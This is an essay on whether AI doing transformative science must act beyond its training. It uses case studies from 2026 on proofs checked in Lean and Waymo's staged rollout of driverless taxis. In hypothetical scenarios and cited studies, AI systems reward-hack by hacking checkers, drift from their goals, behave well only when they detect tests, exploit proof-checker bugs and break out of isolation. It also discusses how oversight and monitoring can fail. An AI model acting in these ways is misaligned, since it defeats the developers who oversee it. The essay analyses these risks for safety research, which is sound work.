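An AI might behave well because of a false belief rather than a good value. Suppose developers train an AI to solve difficult puzzles, and it could cheat by hacking the program that checks its solutions. The developers catch it cheating and give it a low reward. They hope it will come to treat hacking as wrong, but training might instead leave it with the false belief that hacking doesn't work. Its behaviour would be the same either way, because what an agent does depends on both what it wants and what it believes. But a good researcher finds and corrects false beliefs, and once this AI discovers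 that hacking works, it has no reason left to avoid it.

A second possibility is that a constraint is separate from the AI's main goal. Imagine that developers are training an AI to make money legally and ethically, and they penalize it for stealing from some bank accounts. The AI may now want to make money honestly, or it may still just want to make money and have a separate mechanism that rejects actions that look like stealing. In the second case, it has a reason to get around the mechanism, perhaps by hiring people to break the law on its behalf. Gillen and Barnett compare this to a fear of heights, which people try to overcome if it gets in the way of something they want.

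Such a constraint can fail even if the AI learns no new facts. A chess program might have a rule of thumb to keep its bishops far apart, although its goal is to win. It follows the rule when it has little time to search, but when it can look further ahead, it finds and plays winning moves that break the rule.

The last possibility is that the goal itself changes during a long task. An AI trained to solve puzzles might take its goal from each puzzle's description. This works well in training, where tasks are short and nothing else looks like a puzzle description. On a long research project, the AI reads far more text, and some of it may happen to look like new instructions.

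Gillen and Barnett admit that an AI with goals this unstable would most likely break. It becomes dangerous only if it remains competent while its goals change, and they assume that it does because they are discussing AIs that can finish the job. Their argument depends heavily on this assumption. An AI that changes its goal whenever it reads certain text would probably not get through a year of cancer research, and its developers would notice. The other two possibilities are more worrying because an AI with a false belief or an external constraint could do excellent science until it learned that the belief was false or that the constraint no longer held.

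These are thought experiments, so they show what could happen but not how often it would. Developers could also address the false belief by showing the AI that hacking works, letting it try, and still rewarding it only for honest solutions. This is the same remedy as in CoinRun, and it works only for the false beliefs that developers think of.

The essay also suggests a proxy goal that fits the cancer case well. Much of the AI's training would reward it for finding things out and making correct predictions, so it might come to value knowledge for its own sake. Until someone has a cure, learning more about cancer is usually the best way to find one, so the two goals lead to the same actions. Once a treatment works well enough, an AI that wanted a cure would hand over its results and stop, while one that wanted knowledge would still have experiments to run. The goals might also conflict earlier,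 over an experiment that would teach researchers a great deal but harm the patients in it.

So the task does contain a separating shift, though people could catch its early form. An ethics board can turn down a harmful experiment, and a clinical trial can expose a bad drug. But a trial doesn't show what else the AI has been doing on the laboratory's computers, and Gillen and Barnett expect the serious trouble to start with that other activity.

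### Situations that nobody can train on

Developers would like to know in advance how the AI will behave after all this learning. But nobody can yet train an AI on a world in which someone has already cured cancer, or on Carlsmith's world with nanotechnology.

That gap may matter less for this project than it seems to, because a world without cancer arrives only when the work is finished. Until then, the AI works in a world much like the present one. Another of Carlsmith's examples is harder to dismiss. Some tasks take many months or need very expensive equipment, so developers can give an AI only a few of them in training. No company can run ten thousand year-long drug programmes and reward the AI for the good ones. The AI will have to learn mostly from shorter tasks, in which a problem that takes five months to develop never appears.

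It also matters how far a new situation is from the training data, and in what direction. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognize forks. If it trained on forks with three tines and forks with five, a fork with four is new but falls between familiar examples. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further from anything in its training data. A cancer project would probably involve both kinds of novelty. Most new proteins would resemble proteins the AI had already studied, but the discovery that made a cure possible might not resemble anything it had studied.

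Developers can keep testing the AI after the project begins. Carlsmith imagines a button that displays a summary of how an AI behaves across every situation that is safe and available for testing, and suggests that developers could press it whenever they do anything to the AI. In a cancer project, they could copy the AI every week, run the copy through the same few thousand tests and compare the results with the previous week's. The comparison would probably reveal a goal that had changed because of some stray text, and it might reveal a new willingness to hack if one of the tests offered the opportunity. It would miss a change that affects behavior only on dangerous inputs, or an AI that recognized the tests and behaved well on purpose.

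### How much of the work people can keep

Gillen and Barnett argue that if people directed the AI's learning themselves, it would be too slow to be worth having. They support this with a calculation about research on AI alignment. In their example, an assistant can do four hours of human work almost instantly, and a researcher who works twelve hours a day wants to go thirty times as fast. The researcher must then get through 360 hours of work a day, which is 90 four-hour tasks, or one every eight minutes. In those eight minutes, the researcher has to understand four hours' worth of new science and decide what the AI should do next.

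Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the general limit. Let *h* be the share of the original working time that still goes at human pace, and suppose the AI does everything else *s* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

However fast the AI is, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*, where *h* is the share of the original work that people keep. A thirtyfold speed-up therefore leaves people at most one thirtieth of the work, or about 3.3%, and even that assumes the AI's share takes no time. This agrees with Gillen and Barnett's figure that the AI would be doing 97% of the work. If people keep 10%, the project can go at most ten times as fast. With an AI that works a hundred times as fast as a person, it goes about 9.2 times as fast.

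So people who want a thirtyfold speed-up cannot also make most of the decisions, but they may still be able to supervise the work. Under Amdahl's law, review limits the speed-up only when the project has to wait for it, and several people can review different tasks at once. If it takes one hour to review a four-hour task, eight reviewers can handle all 90 tasks in a twelve-hour day, and the project keeps its thirtyfold speed as long as the tasks don't depend on one another. If each task has to wait for someone to review the one before, the project can go at most four times as fast as people would. Gillen and Barnett emphasize that science is often sequential, and the squid are a good example.

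Careful supervision would add relatively little time to an AI's medical research, because the AI would have to wait for biological processes anyway. Cells take time to grow, and doctors have to follow patients for years to find out whether their tumours come back. Suppose a research programme would take people 30 years, including six years of waiting that no AI can shorten. Even if an unsupervised AI did the rest of the work almost instantly, it would still need six years, which is a fivefold speed-up. If people added a whole year of reviews during which everything else stopped, the programme would take seven years and still be more than four times as fast.

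Finishing 30 years of cancer research in seven would transform medicine. Gillen and Barnett want a much larger speed-up because they are mainly thinking about alignment research, which they expect to be in a race against less careful developers. A cancer programme needs that speed only if a company fears a rival will finish first. The strong claim, that transformative work cannot wait for people, therefore looks false for medicine, while the weak claim depends on how drug companies behave.

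An AI that works more slowly still learns. Over seven years it would find out things that nobody knew when its training ended and correct its false beliefs, including any that had been keeping it honest. The extra time helps only if people use it to understand what the AI has learned.

Developers might also try to limit how much the AI remembers between tasks. If they erase its memory after each one, Gillen and Barnett argue, it will spend the whole next task catching up, like a scientist who joins the Manhattan Project for four hours. If they don't erase it, the AI can plan across tasks and build up skills that nobody asked for. One compromise is to start a fresh copy for each task and have it read notes from the earlier ones. An AI reads much faster than a scientist, so catching up should take less time than the comparison suggests, and people can read the notes too. This would fail if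 some of the skills couldn't be written down, or if the notes became too difficult for people to follow. In the second case, Gillen and Barnett advise people to stop using the AI.

Looking back on the essay, Gillen still thought that research on controlling untrustworthy AIs was largely a waste of time. But the field had become popular, and Gillen did not know whether, or where, the argument against it had gone wrong.

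### Whether skills carry over further than values

Gillen and Barnett assume that the AI's skills will survive all this learning, while its good behaviour may not. Soares made an earlier version of this claim in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which predicts that an AI will eventually become very good at subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, far beyond anything it trained on, and that its alignment will fail to keep up. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn". The AI wouldn't have to redesign itself for this to happen, since humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

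Soares's explanation is that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so capable AIs tend to end up with similar skills, but that nothing comparable draws them towards the goals people want them to have. The main analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and gave them hunger and a desire for sex because these helped. When humans became clever enough to understand evolution, they did not adopt passing on their genes as their own goal, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

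*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the company Goodfire AI, explains more clearly why a model's abilities might generalise better than its alignment. Suppose flawed training data has taught a model that the answer to a problem involving logarithms almost always begins with a 2. When the model later uses a logarithm to work out how a suspension bridge will behave in a storm, the result makes no sense, so it finds the mistake and stops relying on that pattern. Now suppose flawed data has taught another model to be nice to people but also to make them emotionally dependent on it. The model may notice this tendency, but it won't make the model's calculations fail, so whether the model tries to change depends on the values it already has.

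This is a good argument that values do not repair themselves, but it does not show that they get worse. An AI that starts out with decent values may keep them if nothing pushes against them. One commenter on Soares's post raised a related doubt about timing. Good scientific reasoning and the single-minded pursuit of goals may have a common basis, but an AI might still become a superb scientist long before it became single-minded. Similarly, mass and energy are equivalent, but people who can produce a lot of energy still can't produce much matter from it.

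In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues, contrary to Soares, that judging an outcome is usually much easier than bringing it about. Young children, for example, know what they want long before they can get it. Language models also learn much about human values from ordinary text, because people love to discuss them. When developers train a model on human ratings, the part that learns to predict the ratings is often a small addition to the main model. And an AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, but one that is unsure how to cure a disease has to try something.

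Millidge admits to not fully understanding how to make an AI act on such judgments, and warns that an AI which tries hard to please an artificial judge may find the judge's mistakes. The admission is central to the dispute. Millidge gives good reasons to think that a capable AI will know what people value, but Soares never denied this. Soares said in advance that a model's good answers to moral questions would be little evidence either way, because answering them is one more skill. An AI could have that skill without acting on its answers, just as a person can understand evolution and still use a condom.

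OpenAI has produced better evidence on whether training in good behaviour carries over to new situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), compared two models that had the same amount of training. In one model, 5% of the training consisted of realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. That model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and significantly worse on only three. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher. In another experiment, the conversations were all about health, and the resulting model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming.

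These results count against the idea that good behaviour is always shallow. They also provide a little evidence about later learning. When Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the specially trained model kept more of its good behaviour than the other. But people chose what the models learned at every stage, and no model spent a year pursuing its own research. Bad behaviour can spread as well. The paper cites earlier work in which models that had learned to write insecure code began to deceive people and give harmful advice.

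Steven Byrnes, in *Sharp left turn discourse*, thinks results from today's models cannot settle the matter, because the danger begins only with open-ended autonomous learning. In this kind of learning, an AI generates ideas, selects the good ones and keeps building on them without limit. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them any new data. Over a long enough time, such learning produces a world full of options that did not exist at the start. The AI's skills keep up with the change because experiments and logic keep exposing errors, but no experiment shows an AI that its values are wrong.

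To illustrate this, Byrnes tells a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago to leave as many descendants as possible. Ev gives them a taste for sweet food and a dislike of pain, checks that they do well in Africa, and then leaves. Ev returns in 2025 to find ice cream, video games and birth control. It isn't clear that the design has failed, since people still have children, but Ev could hardly have predicted the result. Byrnes accepts that AI developers would have an advantage over Ev, who never checked on humans during those 100,000 years. A cancer laboratory could check on its AI every day, though this would help only if people could still understand what they saw.

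In 2025, Byrnes judged that no publicly available model could carry out the whole loop to any significant degree. A model could build on its own ideas within the limited text it could take in at once, but beyond that, people had to retrain it. Byrnes also noted that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. By late 2026, AI had proved several famous ones, often with software checking every step. AI agents now work in large teams and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Within a single project, such a team can carry out the whole loop by proposing ideas, discarding the ones that fail and building on the rest.

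However, what the team learns mostly stays in its notes and results. As far as developers have disclosed, lasting changes to a model still come mainly from training runs that people set up, and people can test the new model before they use it. If a cancer AI retrained itself every night on the day's laboratory results, people would lose that chance to test it.

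## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A cancer drug can look good for years before anyone discovers its faults, so people who let an AI design one need some confidence in the AI as well as in the drug. By contrast, a computer can check a finished mathematical proof in hours, and the check works the same way whoever wrote the proof. This makes the mathematics of 2026 the best candidate for a counterexample to the claim that transformative AI must act far from its training. Within a few months, AI systems settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, and they did it by writing text and running code.

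### A search by 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to speed up without limit in a finite time, a breakdown mathematicians call a singularity. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

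In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI describes how its AI system proved that a singularity can form. The company began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. It gave different versions of the question to separate groups of agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and work for long periods on their own. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove this. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group, while OpenAI monitored them and kept them isolated.

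Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, showing that a singularity can form in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. The staff also used a coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others, and they switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

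Its solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand. The core shrinks and speeds up without limit, but its energy stays finite. An outside force acts on the fluid, and the hard part was keeping that force smooth all the way to the singularity. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already constructed singularities in related equations by combining an infinite series of flows, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. However, the forces in their constructions did not stay smooth. Both OpenAI's system and a competing team built on their work.

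The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) while solving Navier–Stokes. A person reading day and night would need roughly 700 years to read them all, so nobody could have supervised the search by reading along. People could still check the result, because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

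### How a proof checker works

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user starts with two even numbers, 2*m* and 2*n*, and has to produce a whole number *k* such that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*k*. The user offers *k* = *m* + *n* and the rule of arithmetic that makes the two sides equal. A small program called the kernel confirms that the rule applies. If the user offers *k* = *mn* instead, no rule makes the two sides equal, and the kernel rejects the proof. A long proof has millions of such steps, and each must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps.

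The kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of its author's motives, so it would accept the same proofs from an AI that wants to help mathematicians as from one that only wants a high score. The kernel also has no training distribution. It applies the same rules to every proof, however new its ideas, whereas a human referee or an AI reviewer may do worse on a proof unlike any they have seen.

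An author with bad motives could still attack the checker. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding bugs in software, including Lean's kernel. In the summer of 2026 they found several important ones. Some people began to worry that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an agent try this unless asked to. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, so that a false proof would have to fool several different programs. One of the new checkers, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

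The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it made with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean and came with no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

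One day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the Mathlib statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof. They used an exported copy that could not run commands, in case the original files contained malicious code. One checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, as Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

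Claude also wrote con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and an AI that wanted false proofs to pass could try to leave a flaw in the checker. But Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, and checkers from other sources also accepted the Riemann proof, so the same trick would have had to work on all of them.

The Riemann proof bears on Yudkowsky's argument about plans that people cannot understand. Mathematicians accepted the proof before anyone understood it. This was safe because accepting it committed them only to a statement that people had written, and the AI could choose only how to prove it. A design for nanomachines would need a similar statement of everything the machines must do and must never do, and nobody knows how to write one.

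### New ideas and new situations

The vortex was a new idea, but finding it gave the agents no new options. They could still write text, run code, read stored web pages and send each other messages. Their progress changed only what they knew about fluids, whereas each success by the chip-burner changes what it can do and how people respond.

Gillen and Barnett predicted that an AI doing new science would have to keep learning, and these agents did build on their own discoveries for days. The size of the team, the length of the run and the change of model midway may also have been unfamiliar to the model. But these came from how OpenAI organized the work, and ten thousand agents spending four days on a dull problem would have been in an equally unusual situation. Anyone worried about the team's size could use a smaller team, but would probably get the proof later or not at all.

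If developers reward a model whenever a checker accepts its proof, the model may learn the proxy goal of getting proofs accepted instead of proving what people meant. The two goals lead to different actions when the checker has a bug or someone has written the statement incorrectly, so a separating shift can occur even in mathematics. It is less dangerous there because people can run another checker or correct the statement, and a false proof does little harm in the meantime.

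An AI can also fail at many proofs and keep trying, whereas one trying to burn the world's GPUs could not carry on after repeated failures. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so roughly nine out of ten led to nothing in the release.

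Some of the published work was also wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not. Lean's kernel catches this kind of error, which a tired reader can miss, but three cases are too few to measure how much Lean helps.

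### What the checker does not cover

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A careless author might state this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

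A mistake that makes a theorem impossible to prove would come to light, but one that makes it easier is more worrying. If someone accidentally defined the function in the Riemann hypothesis so that it never equals zero, the hypothesis would be trivially true, and every checker would accept a one-line proof. The actual proof avoided this danger because its statement came from Mathlib, but many advanced subjects aren't in Mathlib yet. When the company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library, so AI had helped to write the statement as well as the proof. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the most exotic groups.

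Lean code can also prove less than a reader assumes. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 in his Xena post for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more. Even when the code proves the right theorem, the written proof may be different. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem stands, but the Lean check does not confirm the written explanation of why it is true.

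A proof checker also can't be used to decide which problems are worth solving. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Mathematicians value hard problems partly for the methods they invent while working on them, and a proof that nobody can follow may teach them little. In November, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked the Riemann proof last of three new results by how well people had "digested" them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but fear that a rushed one would do lasting damage.

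The Navier–Stokes proof also led to a dispute over credit. The rumours that prompted OpenAI's effort concerned work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, on related equations. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule this out. According to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026), the dispute raises the question of whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

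This episode is also some evidence that people racing to publish will still run a check that takes only hours. Buckmaster and Alpöge published early because word of their progress had leaked, and they were careless about the writing. Buckmaster apologized that one of their papers was "AI slop". But they still took care that their theorems were true, and held back a fourth result partly because its Lean verification had not finished.

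A correct theorem can be used to do harm. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes work on lattice cryptography, the basis of much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If an AI proved that such a scheme was weak, the proof would be as useful to attackers as to the people trying to repair the scheme. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so it would accept this one regardless of how it might be used.

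Lean also doesn't check what agents do on the way to a proof. It would accept a correct proof from an agent that had broken out of its isolated environment to get more computing power. This matters because the AIs that find proofs can often do many other things. OpenAI used a general-purpose model, not trained specifically for mathematics, to disprove a famous conjecture about distances between points. So even when Lean checks the proofs, developers need monitoring and isolation, and these protect people only if they work on the model being used.

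### Beyond mathematics

Suppose a team of AI agents searched DNA databases for new enzymes instead of a proof. They might find a group of genes that looks like a relative of CRISPR, a system that bacteria use to defend against viruses and that biologists have adapted to edit genes. The agents could describe every gene in the group and still not know what the enzymes do.

Searching a database is no stranger for an AI than searching for a proof, but a computer cannot fully check the results. It can confirm that the DNA sequences exist and look like known ones, but only laboratory work can show what the enzymes do in a living cell. Biologists who wanted to use the enzymes in patients would also have to find out whether these cut DNA in the wrong places, which they could not learn from a database.

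Probably only a small part of science has a check as easy to run and as reliable as Lean's. People must be able to write down exactly what counts as a right answer, and a computer must be able to confirm it without new observations. Mathematics and much of theoretical computer science meet this standard, and so does some software. Con-leche is itself a program that an AI wrote and proved correct, although the proof doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns it into machine code. Physics meets the standard only in part. Lean can confirm that the Navier–Stokes equations allow infinite speeds, but real water consists of molecules and never moves infinitely fast.

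For the same reason, the result has no immediate practical use, as Quanta Magazine points out. Tao had said in advance that settling the question would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate. A defender of the strong claim could reply that these proofs have transformed mathematics but not the world, and that an AI that transformed the world would have to work outside mathematics.

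This reply is only partly right. A theorem changes nothing outside mathematics until someone acts on it, but the AI that proved it need not be the one to act. If an AI found a much faster algorithm and proved it correct, engineers could install it in factories and power grids themselves, long after the AI had finished. Industry adopted Haber's method for making ammonia in the same way. So the strong claim fails for any transformative result that people can check and apply themselves. The weak claim still holds if companies prefer to let an AI apply the result too, since a proof checker can't check the actions of an AI that runs a power grid.

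## Driverless taxis extended city by city

A driverless taxi acts in the world all day, and nobody can check its driving in advance the way a computer checks a proof. The car finishes a left turn across traffic before a person could review it. Taxi companies therefore keep the AI in conditions much like those it has already handled and widen those conditions a little at a time, which is the precaution optimists recommend for transformative AI in general. The best-documented trial of this approach is by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. A few thousand taxis aren't transformative, but an AI that took over most driving would change the economy a great deal, because driving is one of the world's most common jobs.

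### Where a car may drive

A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, including places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. One car's domain might be the streets of Phoenix at up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, but not in snow. When conditions fall outside the domain, the car has to stop driving. The domain differs from the training distribution, because a company can train a car on simulated floods and still keep it out of real ones, and it can approve a street where something later happens that training never covered.

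Waymo has slowly expanded where its driverless taxis operate. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company operates in 15 US cities and prepares for each expansion with trials on closed courses, then phased testing on public roads. Waymo added freeways separately, and by November 2026 it had opened them in only five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

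This is staged deployment, in which each new city or type of road is one small step. If errors become slightly more common in a new city, the company can notice while it has a few dozen cars there rather than a thousand.

A company can also have to withdraw from roads where its cars already drive. In May 2026, Waymo cars drove into construction zones on Bay Area freeways. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) describes how the company suspended freeway service, updated its software and prepared to return at the end of July. In November, three more cars entered a closed construction site on Highway 101, and another appeared to try to get past police who were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo from its freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo stopped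 freeway driving in the rest of the country too.

Nobody was hurt at the Highway 101 site, and regulators could withdraw permission, so in one sense the precaution worked. But the company had already found this problem, changed the software and returned to the freeways, and the cars made the same kind of mistake again. Construction zones are difficult for this approach because the road is familiar and inside the domain, but the situation on it may not be.

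Staged deployment also takes time. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and 17 years later most American cities still have no Waymo taxis. This is evidence against the strong claim, because it shows that people can hand over a large, valuable job in small steps. It counts less against the weak claim, because a company that feared a rival would finish first might not wait that long. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes Tesla and Amazon's Zoox as racing to expand in several cities.

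### The crash record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It says they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

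To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo takes police-reported crashes and the miles people drive in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also corrects for the roughly one third that people never report to the police. It can't adjust for time of day, and none of the five places gets much snow. The comparison shows that Waymo's cars do better than the people now on the road, but that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is a lower standard than a sober and attentive driver. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so 271 million miles are too few to conclude much about deaths.

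These are the company's own figures, but an independent study also found a lower crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, looked at crashes over 50 million driverless miles that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate 68% below that of human drivers. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives the results by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

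So the AI drives well within its domain. However, both studies average over all the driving in a period, nearly all of it on ordinary days. They also count only crashes, so neither total would include a taxi that stops in a junction for an hour with an ambulance behind it.

### How small mistakes grow

Even on an ordinary day, a driverless car's own mistakes can put it in situations unlike those it was trained on. Suppose an AI learns to drive by imitating recordings of a good human driver who rarely leaves the middle of the lane. If the AI makes a small mistake and drifts towards the edge, it has few examples of what to do there, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further out.

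Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose a drive has *T* steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations the teacher visits, the AI departs from the teacher's choice with probability ε. The chance that it first goes wrong at any given step is then at most ε. In the worst case it never recovers, which costs up to 1 for each remaining step, so at most *T*. Adding this up over *T* possible steps gives an extra cost of up to

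*T* × ε × *T* = *T*²ε.

In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger. The AI drives, the researchers record where it ends up, and the teacher gives the right action for each of those places. The researchers add these answers to the training data, retrain the AI and repeat, so the AI trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to. If the teacher could recover from any single mistake with a small, fixed loss in performance, the AI's total loss relative to the teacher is only of order *T*ε.

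For a drive of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.0001, the two bounds are 100 and 0.1, ignoring constants. These are upper limits, not forecasts, but they differ by a factor of 1,000, and that factor grows with the length of the task. In a racing game, an AI that only imitated kept falling off the track however much data it received, while one trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds. Waymo's researchers ran into the same problem in 2018 with a driving model called ChauffeurNet. Imitating 30 million examples was not enough, so they added artificial examples in which the car had been knocked off course.

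The better bound requires that somebody know the right action in the strange places where the AI ends up, and that mistakes be recoverable. Both conditions are easy to meet in a racing game. But an AI doing a year of original research may end up where no teacher knows the right action. And if a single mistake can be fatal, the harm from a mistake isn't small and fixed, so the better bound gives little reassurance.

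### Asking for help

If an AI's mistakes can't be corrected afterwards, it might ask for help before making them. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun with an agent that had learned to run right instead of getting the coin. Its mentor, a second agent trained with the coin in random places, chose the move whenever the first agent asked for help. Across 1,000 levels, the agent collected more coins with every method of asking than it did without help.

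Getting the agent to ask at the right time was harder. The researchers first made it ask whenever it was unsure which move to make, but it usually jumped over the coin without hesitation and asked only at the right-hand wall. Having it ask when a separate program flagged an unusual observation worked better. But asking at random moments worked about as well as using that program, and clearly better than relying on the agent's own uncertainty.

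Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask, to see what a good method would look like. The first used the game screen and had the agent ask 11.4% of the time when the coin was there and never when it was absent. The second used only the agent's internal representation of the screen and had it ask more often when there was no coin. This program had learned to have the agent ask near ledges, where coins often were. The agent's internal representation apparently didn't include the coin. Going right had always been enough in training, so the agent had never needed to detect the coin, which would have shown that something was wrong.

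Benjamin Plaut, who worked on this experiment, has also helped to prove that asking for help can succeed in principle. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell score each step by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, then multiply the scores to get the chance of avoiding one throughout the task. They first show that, without further assumptions, any agent must either keep asking for help at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

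The second result is much better, but it rests on two assumptions. What the mentor knows about one situation must carry over to similar ones, and the mentor's way of acting must be simple enough for an agent to learn when no catastrophes are possible. Under these assumptions, there is a method by which the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help falls towards zero. For example, if the number of requests grew as the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in the first million. A follow-up in 2025 extended the approach to tasks in which the agent's actions determine what it faces next, including actions nobody can undo.

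The CoinRun agent shows how the assumption about similar situations can fail. To an agent that ignores coins, a level with the coin in the middle looks just like the levels it trained on. The theorem also assumes a mentor who always answers. It limits how many questions an agent asks in total but not how many agents ask at the same moment, which was the difficulty Waymo's cars had.

### The San Francisco power cut

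On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited where they were, often in traffic.

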